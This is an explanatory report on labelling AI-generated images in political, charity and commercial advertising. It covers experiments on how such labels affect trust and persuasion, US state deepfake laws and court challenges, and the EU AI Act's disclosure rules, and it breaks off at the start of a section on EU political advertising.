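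AI labels seem to have even less effect on opinions about policy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The argument shifted opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, the label made no significant difference to how far their opinions shifted or how accurate they thought the message was. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a news article about a proposed policy on 3,861 people from a randomly selected British panel. Readers of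 the labelled article thought it less accurate but were no less supportive of the policy.

These experiments used text, and labels probably affect images differently. An argument about student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. But a picture of a politician taking a bribe persuades mainly because viewers think it happened, so they have more reason to change their minds when they learn that AI made it. In election advertising, a label should therefore weaken a deepfake of an opponent more than an AI voice reading out tax figures. None of the experiments described here compared the two directly.

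The distinction between authenticity and trust also explains the result in *From AI labels to trust* (Fu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). The 617 participants watched a five-minute AI video about a time-management technique. A small label in the corner throughout the video made it seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share it, because viewers don't much need the presenter of a time-management video to be real.

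Trust in the sender matters most to a sponsor, but Wittenberg and colleagues didn't measure it. Schilke and Reimann measured it in 13 experiments, which *Unspectacular Feed* summarises. People who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A compulsory label may do less damage, though. Kunz, Le and colleagues found that consumers reacted better when an advertiser seemed to be responding to outside pressure than when it volunteered the information. They wonder whether that advantage will last once labels are so common that people stop noticing them.

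Clicks on commercial ads are the closest thing to evidence about behaviour, and the reported losses there are bigger. MediaCat summarises a 2026 paper by Patil and Rice whose eight studies combine Meta advertising data with experiments. People took disclosure as a sign that the advertiser had made little effort and that the product was poor. The click-through rate fell by 2.23 percentage points, and the effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker for ads that stressed the efficiency of machines.

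The 2.23-point fall in click rate can't apply to ordinary display ads, because a rate can't fall by more than its starting value, and Charity Right's photographs got clicks from only 0.24% of views. The ads behind the figure must have had an unusually high click rate, or some of the clicks may have come from participants in an artificial setting. MediaCat doesn't give the starting rate, so it's hard to judge how large the loss was.

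Another experiment by researchers at New York University and Emory University compared ads made by human experts, human-made ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the fully AI-generated ads got the best click-through rates. Mobilocard's company blog post *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) puts the improvement at as much as 19% and reports that clicks fell by 31.5% when viewers learned that AI had made the ads. If both figures describe the same ads, and the fall starts from the higher rate, then a disclosed AI ad got about 18% fewer clicks than a human one (1.19 × 0.685 = 0.815).

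Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) analysed TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures, and ran experiments to find out why disclosure reduced engagement. They attribute the drop mainly to a weaker "parasocial" connection, the one-sided bond viewers feel with someone they follow, because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. Candidates who talk to supporters on camera rely on a similar bond. A weaker bond would fit Brennen's finding that labels hurt candidates most among voters of their own party, but the candidates in his experiment were strangers, so participants had no such bond with them.

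Advertisers have some ways to regain trust lost through an AI label. Kim (2026), in *When AI admits its flaws*, showed 474 South Koreans ads for an invented robot vacuum cleaner, all with the same AI label. People who read that the machine "sometimes fails to handle corners properly" thought the brand more authentic than people whose ad admitted no flaw. Kim had no unlabelled ads for comparison, so it isn't clear whether the admission fully offset the label's effect. It's also hard to imagine a political campaign admitting its candidate's flaws.

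### When the claim is true

Wittenberg's participants saw only misleading posts, so any drop in belief was an improvement. Election ads also contain true claims, and a label can reduce belief in those too.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people true and false news claims, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, as lawmakers hope, but also made participants more hesitant to believe true claims with AI images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same problem in two experiments on political news posts with 11,044 people. The labels lowered belief in posts, and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

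*It Works When It Works*, also about political images, gives a different result. People who saw an AI label thought humans had played less part in making the image, whether or not AI had made it, but the label didn't change how true they thought it was. The difference from the other experiments may come from the images used or the questions asked, since someone can correctly conclude that a picture is synthetic and still think the situation it illustrates is real.

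Voters need a label to help them tell true claims from false ones. Suppose people rate their belief in true ads at 5 out of 7 and in false ads at 4. If a label lowers both ratings by half a point, viewers become more sceptical but no better at telling the ads apart, and honest advertisers lose as much as dishonest ones. If it lowers belief in false ads by half a point and in true ads by a tenth of a point, the gap grows from 1 point to 1.4 and the label does some good. The experiments that found lower belief in both kinds of ad don't settle which case is closer to the truth, because belief in false claims may have fallen further.

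### Is lost trust a cost or the purpose?

Sweet sees the loss of trust as a harm and argues that the labels don't give viewers the clarity that lawmakers and responsible consultants want. Her best evidence is that viewers became suspicious of the ad made without AI for no good reason. The study also found that people less familiar with the technology were more likely to lose trust, and the Campaign Trend Podcast notes describe them as the voters the labels help least.

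That last step assumes that the suspicion was unjustified. Engadget's writer, covering Brennen's results, called the voters' reaction "pretty fair", since people who learn that a politician has used AI to mislead them have good reason to think less of the politician. FiftyPlusOne treats the AAPC Foundation's findings as a warning to campaigns about using AI, not as a fault in the labels. Voters had already said in the foundation's own poll that a fake video of an opponent was unacceptable with or without a notice. A label that made no difference to their trust would have failed to convey something they consider important.

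Both sides can be right about different ads. A label is meant to reduce trust in an ad that shows an opponent confessing to something invented. If the ad shows a candidate's real record with an AI-generated background, the lost trust is mostly a drawback, unless viewers object to AI itself, for example because of its energy use or its effect on actors' jobs. Those viewers are entitled to object, and they can act on their objection only if the ad is labelled.

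The dispute is therefore largely about which ads must carry a label. If only deceptive ads are labelled, viewers are usually right to distrust labelled ads. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, favours this approach for commercial advertising, and Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* summarises its advice as "Don't label everything." But somebody then has to decide which ads are deceptive, and at first that is normally the advertiser. If every use of AI needs a label, nobody has to make that judgement, but viewers see the same warning on a brightened sky as on a forged confession.

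Brennen's respondents preferred the second approach. They were least supportive of requiring labels only on deceptive uses, which is what most states with such laws had chosen. In MediaScience's study, 60% of consumers wanted a label when AI generates humans, but only 21% wanted one when it is used for colouring and lighting.

The loss of trust from labelling an ad may persuade some campaigns to give up deepfakes, but it gives campaigns that expect the loss and don't expect to be caught a reason to leave the label off. Most ads on the Wesleyan Media Project's list had no label. Where the law doesn't set a type size, campaigns can also legally reduce the loss of trust by using small type.

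A label may not undo the damage to the person in the picture, either. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who know an ad is synthetic "might still have negative emotions" about the public figure it shows. This is a prediction, but it fits Brennen's results, in which the target of a labelled attack did no better than the target of an unlabelled one. FiftyPlusOne predicts instead that a labelled fake could make voters more sceptical of its claim, so that a later, more credible ad making the same claim has less effect.

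### Do unlabelled ads gain credibility?

If people expect AI images to be labelled, they may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. Similarly, in earlier research on fact-checking, labelling some false headlines made people more willing to believe the false headlines without labels.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Participants who saw labels on three of the six AI images rated the unlabelled images 0.057 standard deviations more authentic than people who saw no labels. The margin of error runs from 0.014 to 0.100, so the effect is probably real but very small, about a fifth the size of the label's effect on labelled images.

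Some of that small effect is desirable, because people who trust a real photograph more when it has no label are drawing the right conclusion. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, belief in the real news photographs rose by 0.024, while belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance. But the difference between the two increases could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect is larger for real photographs.

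A rough calculation shows when partial labelling does more harm than good. In the same experiment, a label lowered belief in an AI image by about 0.09. If advertisers label 27% of AI ads, as on Wesleyan's October list, the average change in belief across all AI ads would be

(0.27 × −0.09) + (0.73 × 0.011) = −0.016.

Belief in AI ads as a whole still falls unless advertisers label fewer than about 11% of them, or fewer than about 20% if the effect on unlabelled ads is twice as large. This calculation assumes that the effect on unlabelled ads stays the same however many labels people see, which is unlikely. Someone who almost never sees a label, such as a person following candidates' X accounts, has little reason to infer anything from a missing one.

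However, the average can be misleading because advertisers decide which ads go unlabelled. A campaign that wants to pass off a fake as real will leave the label off, so the small gain in credibility goes to deceptive ads.

The other experiments mostly had similar results. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, in a sample 12 times as large. The total effect in *It Works When It Works* was close to zero, apparently because seeing labelled AI images had two effects that cancelled out. It led people to take later unlabelled images as human-made, but it also made them more suspicious of images in general. The balance could easily differ between a calm week and the last days of an election, when voters constantly hear about deepfakes.

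Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images made participants more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Perfect labelling wouldn't fix this, because a campaign can mislead people by giving a genuine photograph the wrong date or place, and the photograph will correctly have no AI label. Viewers who have learned to look for the label may stop checking for other signs that an ad is misleading.

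Labelling real pictures as well might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that in earlier fact-checking research, adding a "Verified" label to true stories removed the extra credibility that unlabelled false stories had gained, and they suggest testing a "Human-made" label on images in the same way. Charities and campaigns that sign their photographs already have the technical basis for such a label, but putting it on a wrongly captioned photograph would make the false caption more convincing.

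## What must political ads disclose under American law?

Federal law requires most campaign ads to name who paid for them, but it does not require any political ad to disclose that AI made its images. State law therefore determines whether an ad needs an AI label, so an ad that is legal in one state can be a crime in another.

### Labels, bans and metadata

More than 30 states had a law on AI-generated media in political advertising by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Most of these laws require a label. A few, including those in Texas, Minnesota and Maryland, ban deceptive fakes. Colorado and Washington require both a label and a disclosure in the file's metadata. Some states, such as Virginia, let people sue over an AI copy of their face or voice, much as they would over trademark infringement.

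The laws also differ in timing and penalties. Most of the details in this table come from a list compiled by Gueorguieva and colleagues.

| State | Requirement | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Label | Any time | Criminal misdemeanour |
| Wisconsin | Label | Any time | Up to $1,000 per violation |
| New Mexico | Label | 90 days before an election | Up to $1,000 per violation, $20,000 in total |
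| Colorado | Label and metadata | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | At least 10% of what the advertiser paid to promote the deepfake |
| Texas | Ban | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Ban | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | First offence: up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine |

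Some of these fines are small compared with an advertising budget. The unlabelled ads on the Wesleyan list cost roughly $550,000 each to show. If a sponsor spent that much on an illegal deepfake, New Mexico's maximum fine would add less than 4% to the cost, while Colorado's minimum fine would be $55,000. A campaign that expects a label to reduce voters' trust might well choose to pay New Mexico's fine.

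In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have the deepfake taken down, according to Wiley Rein's alert. In Maryland, only the state can enforce the law.

Colorado requires a deepfake's metadata to include the disclosure statement, the name of the AI tool, and the date and time the tool made the deepfake, according to *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a review by MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. Uploading usually strips metadata, so this would mainly help an investigator who obtained the original file.

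### Minnesota's ban, clause by clause

Minnesota's law is among the strictest. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes its main clauses.

It applies to anyone who "disseminates" a deepfake, or agrees to do so, if they know or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake. That includes a voter who reposts a video as well as the committee that made it.

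Many state laws use the phrase "materially deceptive". Minnesota's equivalent test is whether the material is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never took place. An image like "Taxula", the senator's vampire in a suit, would not meet that test, so it would remain legal.

The disclosure requirement applies only if the person shown did not consent. A candidate can therefore authorise an AI version of their own voice, as some Indian candidates did to give speeches in languages they don't speak.

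The sharer must also intend to injure a candidate or influence the result, as nearly everyone who runs an election ad does. The original law covered the 90 days before an election. In 2024, legislators changed the timing and required state and local candidates who break the law to give up the nomination or office, a penalty that worries candidates more than the fine. Those candidates also can't be appointed to an office later.

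The statute has no exception for fakes that carry an AI label.

### Florida's label

Florida's 2024 law covers political ads containing images, video or sound made wholly or partly with generative AI. An ad needs a label only if the AI content appears to show a real person doing something that didn't happen and the sponsor meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue, so most fakes that flatter a candidate are exempt.

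The label must read "Created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)." In a video, it must stay readable throughout and take up at least 4% of the picture's height, or about 43 pixels on a screen 1,080 pixels high. In print, it must be in bold type of at least 12 points. The person who paid for, sponsored or approved an unlabelled ad can face criminal charges.

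MultiState found that some states prescribe the words and font size of the disclosure, while others give only general guidance. A campaign that advertises in several states may need a different label for each.

Most of these laws make some allowance for satire, either by exempting it explicitly or by covering only scenes that a reasonable viewer would believe. Most also let broadcasters show a deepfake in genuine news coverage, though according to Wiley Rein's alert, broadcasters often have to add a warning if they suspect it is fake.

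### One ad in two states

Suppose a political committee makes a realistic video in which a state senator running for re-election tells donors that she plans to close two rural hospitals. She never said this. The committee runs the video on Facebook three weeks before the vote. The table shows how the two laws would treat that ad and variations on it.

| Version of the ad | Florida's AI law | Minnesota's AI law |
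|---|---|---|
| Fake senator, no label | Illegal | Illegal |
| Fake senator, with Florida's label | Legal | Probably illegal, but untested |
| Fake senator, no label, ten months before the vote | Illegal | Legal |
| Flattering fake speech that the senator approved | Legal without a label | Legal without a label |
| Invented nurse says the senator closed her hospital | Unclear | Legal without a label |

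The second row is uncertain because of a court ruling about parody. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, held that videos labelled as parody aren't deepfakes under the state's law, because the label warns viewers not to take them as fact. The committee could argue that an "AI-generated" label does the same. But an AI label doesn't show that the message is a joke, so viewers may still believe that the senator really holds those views. MultiState lists Minnesota among the states that ban deceptive fakes even with a disclaimer.

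The nurse is more troubling, because she could mislead voters just as badly. Minnesota's law depends on the consent of the person depicted, and her image depicts no real person. *Kohls v. Ellison*, a summary by States United, which helped defend the law in court, describes the law as covering real people. In Florida, a prosecutor could argue that a lifelike nurse "appears" to be a real person, but the ad's sponsor would reply that legislators meant an identifiable person.

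### The First Amendment

Several courts have blocked these laws because the First Amendment protects political speech, including much that is false. Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts as little speech as necessary, as Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* explains.

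Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr Reagan", brought the best-known cases. In July 2024 he published a video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, labelled as parody. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected, and the state enacted two new laws that September.

California's AB 2655 required large social media platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. The court held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, overrides AB 2655. The ruling didn't settle whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

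AB 2839 targeted people who post deepfakes, and applied from 120 days before an election until 60 days after. Spoto, in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reports that it allowed lawsuits against users who posted or reposted banned deepfakes and required labels on satire. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of the law, observing that the required label would have filled the entire screen in Kohls's video.

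In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) then ruled for Kohls and the other challengers and permanently blocked California's law. He found that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). Fortune (2026) still described the law as blocked in late July 2026. A court has also blocked Hawaii's law.

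Viewpoint discrimination is the hardest problem for lawmakers. A law that covers only damaging fakes, because those do the most harm, treats criticism of a candidate worse than praise. If legislators extend the law to flattering fakes, it restricts more speech, and a judge may find it too broad.

Montana's law ran into this difficulty even though it only requires a disclaimer on negative ads, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes it. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former legislator, sent out flyers with altered photographs that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons. All three filed complaints. Bartel's lawyers say the images weren't deepfakes, while the law's sponsor, Janet Ellis, told a local television station that the law "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *A Montana law restricting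 AI-generated political content heard in federal court*.

On 16 September 2026 a federal judge agreed that protecting elections is a compelling interest, but found that the law was too broad and favoured some viewpoints over others. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the order protects only Bartel and his committee, because the Supreme Court has limited judges' power to block a law for everyone. Other Montana advertisers still had to label such ads, seven weeks before the November election. The order is preliminary, so the judge could still rule differently after a full hearing.

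### Minnesota's unfinished cases

Minnesota's ban is still in force, but only because no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. In January 2025 a district judge denied them a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that decision.

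Kohls lost because his videos carry a parody label. The law didn't apply to them, so he couldn't show the harm required for standing, the right to bring a case. He argued that the law would stop others from sharing his work, but people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and he had no evidence that anyone had decided against sharing his work.

Franson did have standing, since viewers could have taken her unlabelled repost as real. But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the judges thought the delay was reason enough to refuse a temporary order blocking it. The district court can still strike the law down when it decides the full case.

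The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with expert statements that free debate can't undo the effect of a deepfake. One of them, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited an article that ChatGPT had made up. The judge excluded his statement, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), an account by the lawyers for Kohls and Franson. The state's argument is still serious, especially for a fake released the day before a vote, when the candidate has almost no time to reply.

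The same account reports that the appeals court refused to rehear the case, which is now on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit from Musk's company X. In December 2025 a judge ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, according to FindLaw. X then amended its case, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that Ellison has asked the judge to dismiss the new version too, arguing that X still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution.

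### Oregon's test case

Oregon's label law took effect before the 2024 election, but nobody tested its enforcement until 2026, when state officials began investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost the Republican primary for a seat in Congress.

*Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the videos that Lockwood posted without AI labels. In one, the Democratic congresswoman Janelle Bynum, dressed in an exaggerated McDonald's uniform, hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, Bynum has claws, Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes, and the two menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. That video had more than 300,000 views by July.

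Oregon's law covers "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" doing or saying something that didn't occur, and it exempts satire and parody. Lockwood denies breaking the law and calls the complaint frivolous censorship. He has a strong argument on the wording, since hardly anyone would believe that the governor's eyes glow red, and commenters spotted the AI at once. A looser reading could cover the depiction because viewers would recognise the two politicians as real people, but it would leave the word "believe" with little meaning, and the satire exemption would probably still protect him.

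He also posted an apparently AI-generated scene of black-clad rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland. Some viewers could plausibly have mistaken it for news footage, so it is potentially more deceptive than the Satanic ritual. But the law may be harder to apply to it, because the crowd is not obviously made up of real individuals.

If investigators decide that Lockwood broke the law, they can take him to court, where the maximum fine is $10,000. The case was still open in July 2026. Mary Doyle, a Democrat running for Congress in another district, filed the complaint in mid-May, having learned about the rules as a candidate. Officials were also investigating whether a candidate for a county commission had used AI images of herself. Minnesota's law would not cover such images, because she consented to them.

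Complaints like Doyle's will tend to target the most outrageous ads, since rivals notice those. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that there has been too little litigation under the state laws to establish which uses of AI they cover.

### Federal agencies and Congress

In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, to write a rule on deceptive AI ads. The commissioners declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation confirming that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used.

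The federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is narrow. It prohibits federal candidates and their agents from falsely claiming to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent, and prohibits anyone from raising money by posing as a candidate or party. If an ad shows a fake image of an opponent but ends with "paid for by" and the real sponsor's name, the sponsor can argue that it never pretended to be the opponent's campaign. The ban doesn't require a label, and the part about damaging an opponent doesn't apply to independent groups.

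The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had proposed a disclosure rule that July. It would have required television and radio stations, along with cable and satellite companies, to ask advertisers whether a political ad contained AI content, and to disclose any such content on air and in their public files. The proposal covered issue ads as well as candidate ads, so it would have reached much further than most state laws, but it didn't cover online advertising. The FCC never adopted it. In September 2026 there were still no federal rules on AI in elections, according to Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

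Congress has not passed a law on AI in political ads either. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would ban materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates. A second bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require labels. A Senate committee approved both in May 2024.

In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic congresswoman from Ohio, proposed a bill to label simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that advertisers could use either "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol containing the letters "AI", similar to the copyright sign. Many advertisers would presumably choose the symbol, since MediaScience's icon informed fewer viewers than its text labels did. As described, the bill would not cover invented voters.

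Some supporters of the state laws worry that Congress will override them. Public Citizen has urged Congress to protect the states' authority to regulate AI while the federal government fails to act.

### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law on invented people applies to commercial rather than political advertising. Since 9 June 2026, advertisers have had to disclose conspicuously when an ad contains a "synthetic performer", meaning a figure, made with generative AI or other software, that gives the impression of a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

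The law applies only if the advertiser actually knows that the performer is synthetic. The National Trust, which blamed TikTok's software for AI images it had never chosen, would have had a defence under such a rule. The law exempts audio ads and ads that use AI only to translate a performer's speech. It also makes allowances for ads promoting films, games and similar works.

The duty applies to people who deal in property or services as a business, when they advertise them for a commercial purpose. An appeal for donations to feed children doesn't sell anything to the donor, and neither does an ad asking for a vote or for support on a climate bill. On a natural reading, the law therefore doesn't cover most charity, issue and election advertising.

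Charities do sell things, however, so the law could plausibly apply if a museum advertised tickets with an AI-generated family or a charity shop advertised clothes with an AI-generated model. Membership is harder to classify because it can be partly a gift and partly a payment for entry. A cautious charity would label a synthetic performer in any New York ad that offers something in return for money.

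New York also has a provision, cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, that makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's picture or voice for advertising or trade without their written consent, but it doesn't cover people who don't exist.

### Advertising that the rules don't reach

Even in election campaigns, the laws don't cover many candidates. Among the candidates whose website material Gueorguieva and colleagues collected for 2023 to 2025, 7.5% were subject to a state ban, 32.5% to a disclosure law and 60% to neither. More states have passed laws since then, but many of those laws apply only for part of the year. WashU Law's *Political Media*, an overview from Washington University in St Louis, says these laws typically target fakes showing candidates saying or doing things they didn't.

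A generated sunset or cheering crowd therefore rarely needs a label, which helps explain why Gueorguieva and colleagues found no labels on the X posts they checked.

State election laws cover issue groups mainly when they campaign in an election. Florida's law can apply to an ad that tries to deceive voters about a ballot issue. Wisconsin's is broader, covering communications about "political or social issues" that aim to influence the outcome of an election, even if they aren't deceptive. An ad there showing an AI-generated worker complaining about a tax might need a label. But a climate group that used an AI-generated flood to ask people to eat less meat, without trying to influence an election, would not need a label under any of the state election laws described here.

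Charity appeals are further outside these laws. Charity Right's images of invented children didn't portray a candidate, seek a vote or sell a product. If the charity had shown them to Americans under today's rules, neither the state election laws nor New York's performer law would have required a label. The same is true of Amnesty International's AI-generated images of Colombian protesters, unless an election was involved.

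Ordinary fraud law still applies. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court held that states can punish fundraisers who deliberately mislead donors about where their money goes. A charity that put an AI-generated face on an appeal and told donors that this girl would receive their $30 a month could face a serious fraud case. If the same face appeared above a truthful account of the charity's school meals, the case would be much weaker, even if every donor believed the girl was real.

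## What do the European Union and other countries require?

American laws on AI in political ads do not cover Charity Right's pictures of invented children, but a charity that published similar pictures in the European Union today would probably have to label them. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, sets a general rule on deepfakes that covers any organisation publishing one, whether to seek votes, donations or sales.

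### Marks for software and labels for people

Under Article 50, the company that supplies an AI system, which the Act calls the provider, must mark what the system produces so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses the system professionally, called the deployer, must tell people when a picture, video or recording is a deepfake.

If a charity's designer makes a picture of a flooded village with ChatGPT, OpenAI has to mark the file and the charity has to add a visible label. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the charity can't rely on OpenAI's mark because viewers would need special tools to find it.

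Providers don't have to mark minor edits. The Commission's examples include lightening a picture and removing dust spots. They must mark edits that add or remove people if this changes what the picture means. The exemption won't necessarily help the photographers who complained that Meta had labelled their genuine pictures, because companies can still mark exempt images.

### Is an invented child a deepfake?

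The AI Act defines deepfakes much more broadly than most American state laws do. The term covers AI-generated or AI-edited content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful.

The Commission counts a subject as "existing" if it "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", and it interprets "persons" to include realistic AI-generated characters. A photorealistic image of an invented child in a refugee camp easily meets that test, even though there is no real child for it to resemble.

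The remaining question is whether the picture falsely appears authentic. It can be a deepfake even if nobody meant to deceive. If the charity can foresee that elderly people or people who know little about AI will see the appeal, a picture that would fool them may meet this test.

Charity Right's comparison with stock photographs wouldn't help much here, because a stock photograph shows a real child and the Commission treats the involvement of real people as part of what makes content authentic. On the Commission's reading, an AI-generated image of an invented child in an ordinary appeal is a deepfake and needs a label.

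A court could still reject that reading, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A charity could reasonably argue that legislators chose the word "existing" deliberately, and that the word adds very little meaning if it includes anything that could exist. The Commission argues that the rule is meant to reduce deception, and that an invented scene can deceive as easily as a copied one. Even on the narrow reading, the charity might lose if the background resembled a real camp or earthquake, because the definition also covers places and events.

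The table applies the Commission's reading to some of the images discussed earlier, as if an organisation had made them for an EU audience today.

| Image | Deepfake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Charity Right's unlabelled children | Yes | Realistic people in what looks like a photograph |
| Amnesty's Colombian protesters | Probably | Realistic people at a kind of event that really happened |
| Food bank volunteers with a passer-by erased | No | The Commission lists removing a passer-by as a minor edit |
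| Photographic picture of a flooded Miami | Probably, unless the ad makes clear that it shows the future | Real place, plausible event |
| WWF Denmark's gorilla face made of cocoa powder | Probably not | Nobody would take it for a record of a real animal |
| James Talarico as the vampire "Taxula" | Probably not | Real person, but no potential to mislead |

### Satire and art

American parody exemptions usually remove the duty to label, but the AI Act still requires disclosure of a deepfake in an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The publisher can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example by putting the icon beside a video instead of on it, or in exhibition notes.

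The Commission's example of satire is a manipulated image of a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock the politician's decisions. It says "evidently" should be read strictly. If the audience might not realise that something is satire, the ordinary duty applies, and a work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. Under that test, the Republican video in which an AI version of Talarico reads out his real posts would probably need a full label, because it tells voters what he wrote as well as mocking him.

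Whether the lighter rule applies to a picture can depend on its context. Visitors to Breast Cancer Now's "Gallery of Hope" could see that it was an artistic project. If the charity used one of those pictures in a Facebook appeal without mentioning the project, its claim to the lighter rule would be much weaker.

### Who has to add the label

The deployer is whoever decides whether and how to use AI. If a charity commissions an ad but doesn't control whether or how the agency uses AI, the charity is not the deployer and the labelling duty falls on the agency. A platform that only carries the ad isn't a deployer either.

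The AI ads that the National Trust blamed on TikTok's software would be a hard case for this test. In an EU country, the Trust could argue that it never decided to use AI, but a regulator might answer that the Trust was responsible for its account settings.

The EU AI Act exempts private individuals from its labelling duty when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media. An unpaid supporter who fakes a video of a rival candidate may therefore have no duty to label it. Minnesota's ban has no exemption for personal use.

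The Act applies to foreign organisations that can foresee people in the EU seeing their deepfakes. The Commission's examples include posting on the globally accessible internet. Taken literally, that would cover an American Senate campaign that posts a deepfake of its opponent on X, though a European regulator seems very unlikely to pursue one.

### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show companies how to comply. Providers that sign it generally agree to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark.

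Deployers that sign the code agree to use an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI", and the EU offers a free version. The label must appear, or seem to appear, on the content itself, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking. In a video, it must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The code only encourages signatories to keep the label on screen throughout and sets no minimum size, so it is looser than Florida's law on both points.

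Viewers may not learn much from an icon alone. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic icon more easily when it came with a word such as "modified", according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. The code encourages deployers to add such words but doesn't require them to.

The label's stated purpose in the code is to tell people that content is artificial, not whether it is trustworthy. The label experiments suggest that viewers sometimes confuse the two.

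By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one section, and 219 of them had signed the section for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). The deployers include several offices of McCann, an advertising agency, and agencies often have the duty to label. I can see no well-known political party or international aid charity on the list. Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the section for providers, but Midjourney has not. If Midjourney offers its service in the EU, it must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

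### Start dates and fines

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Union adopted that July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market, but it gave deployers no extra time.

Deployers don't have to label deepfakes that they generated before 2 August 2026, although the Commission encourages it. A charity with a library of AI pictures from 2025 can apparently keep using them unlabelled in new appeals. An organisation that relies on this exception would need proof of the date, such as the time stamp in a file's signed metadata.

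National authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. If a regulator treated a charity with an income of €400,000 as a small enterprise, it could fine the charity at most €12,000. The law firm Reed Smith says that leaving out an AI disclosure in advertising could also count as a misleading omission under EU consumer law.

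### The EU's rules on political advertising

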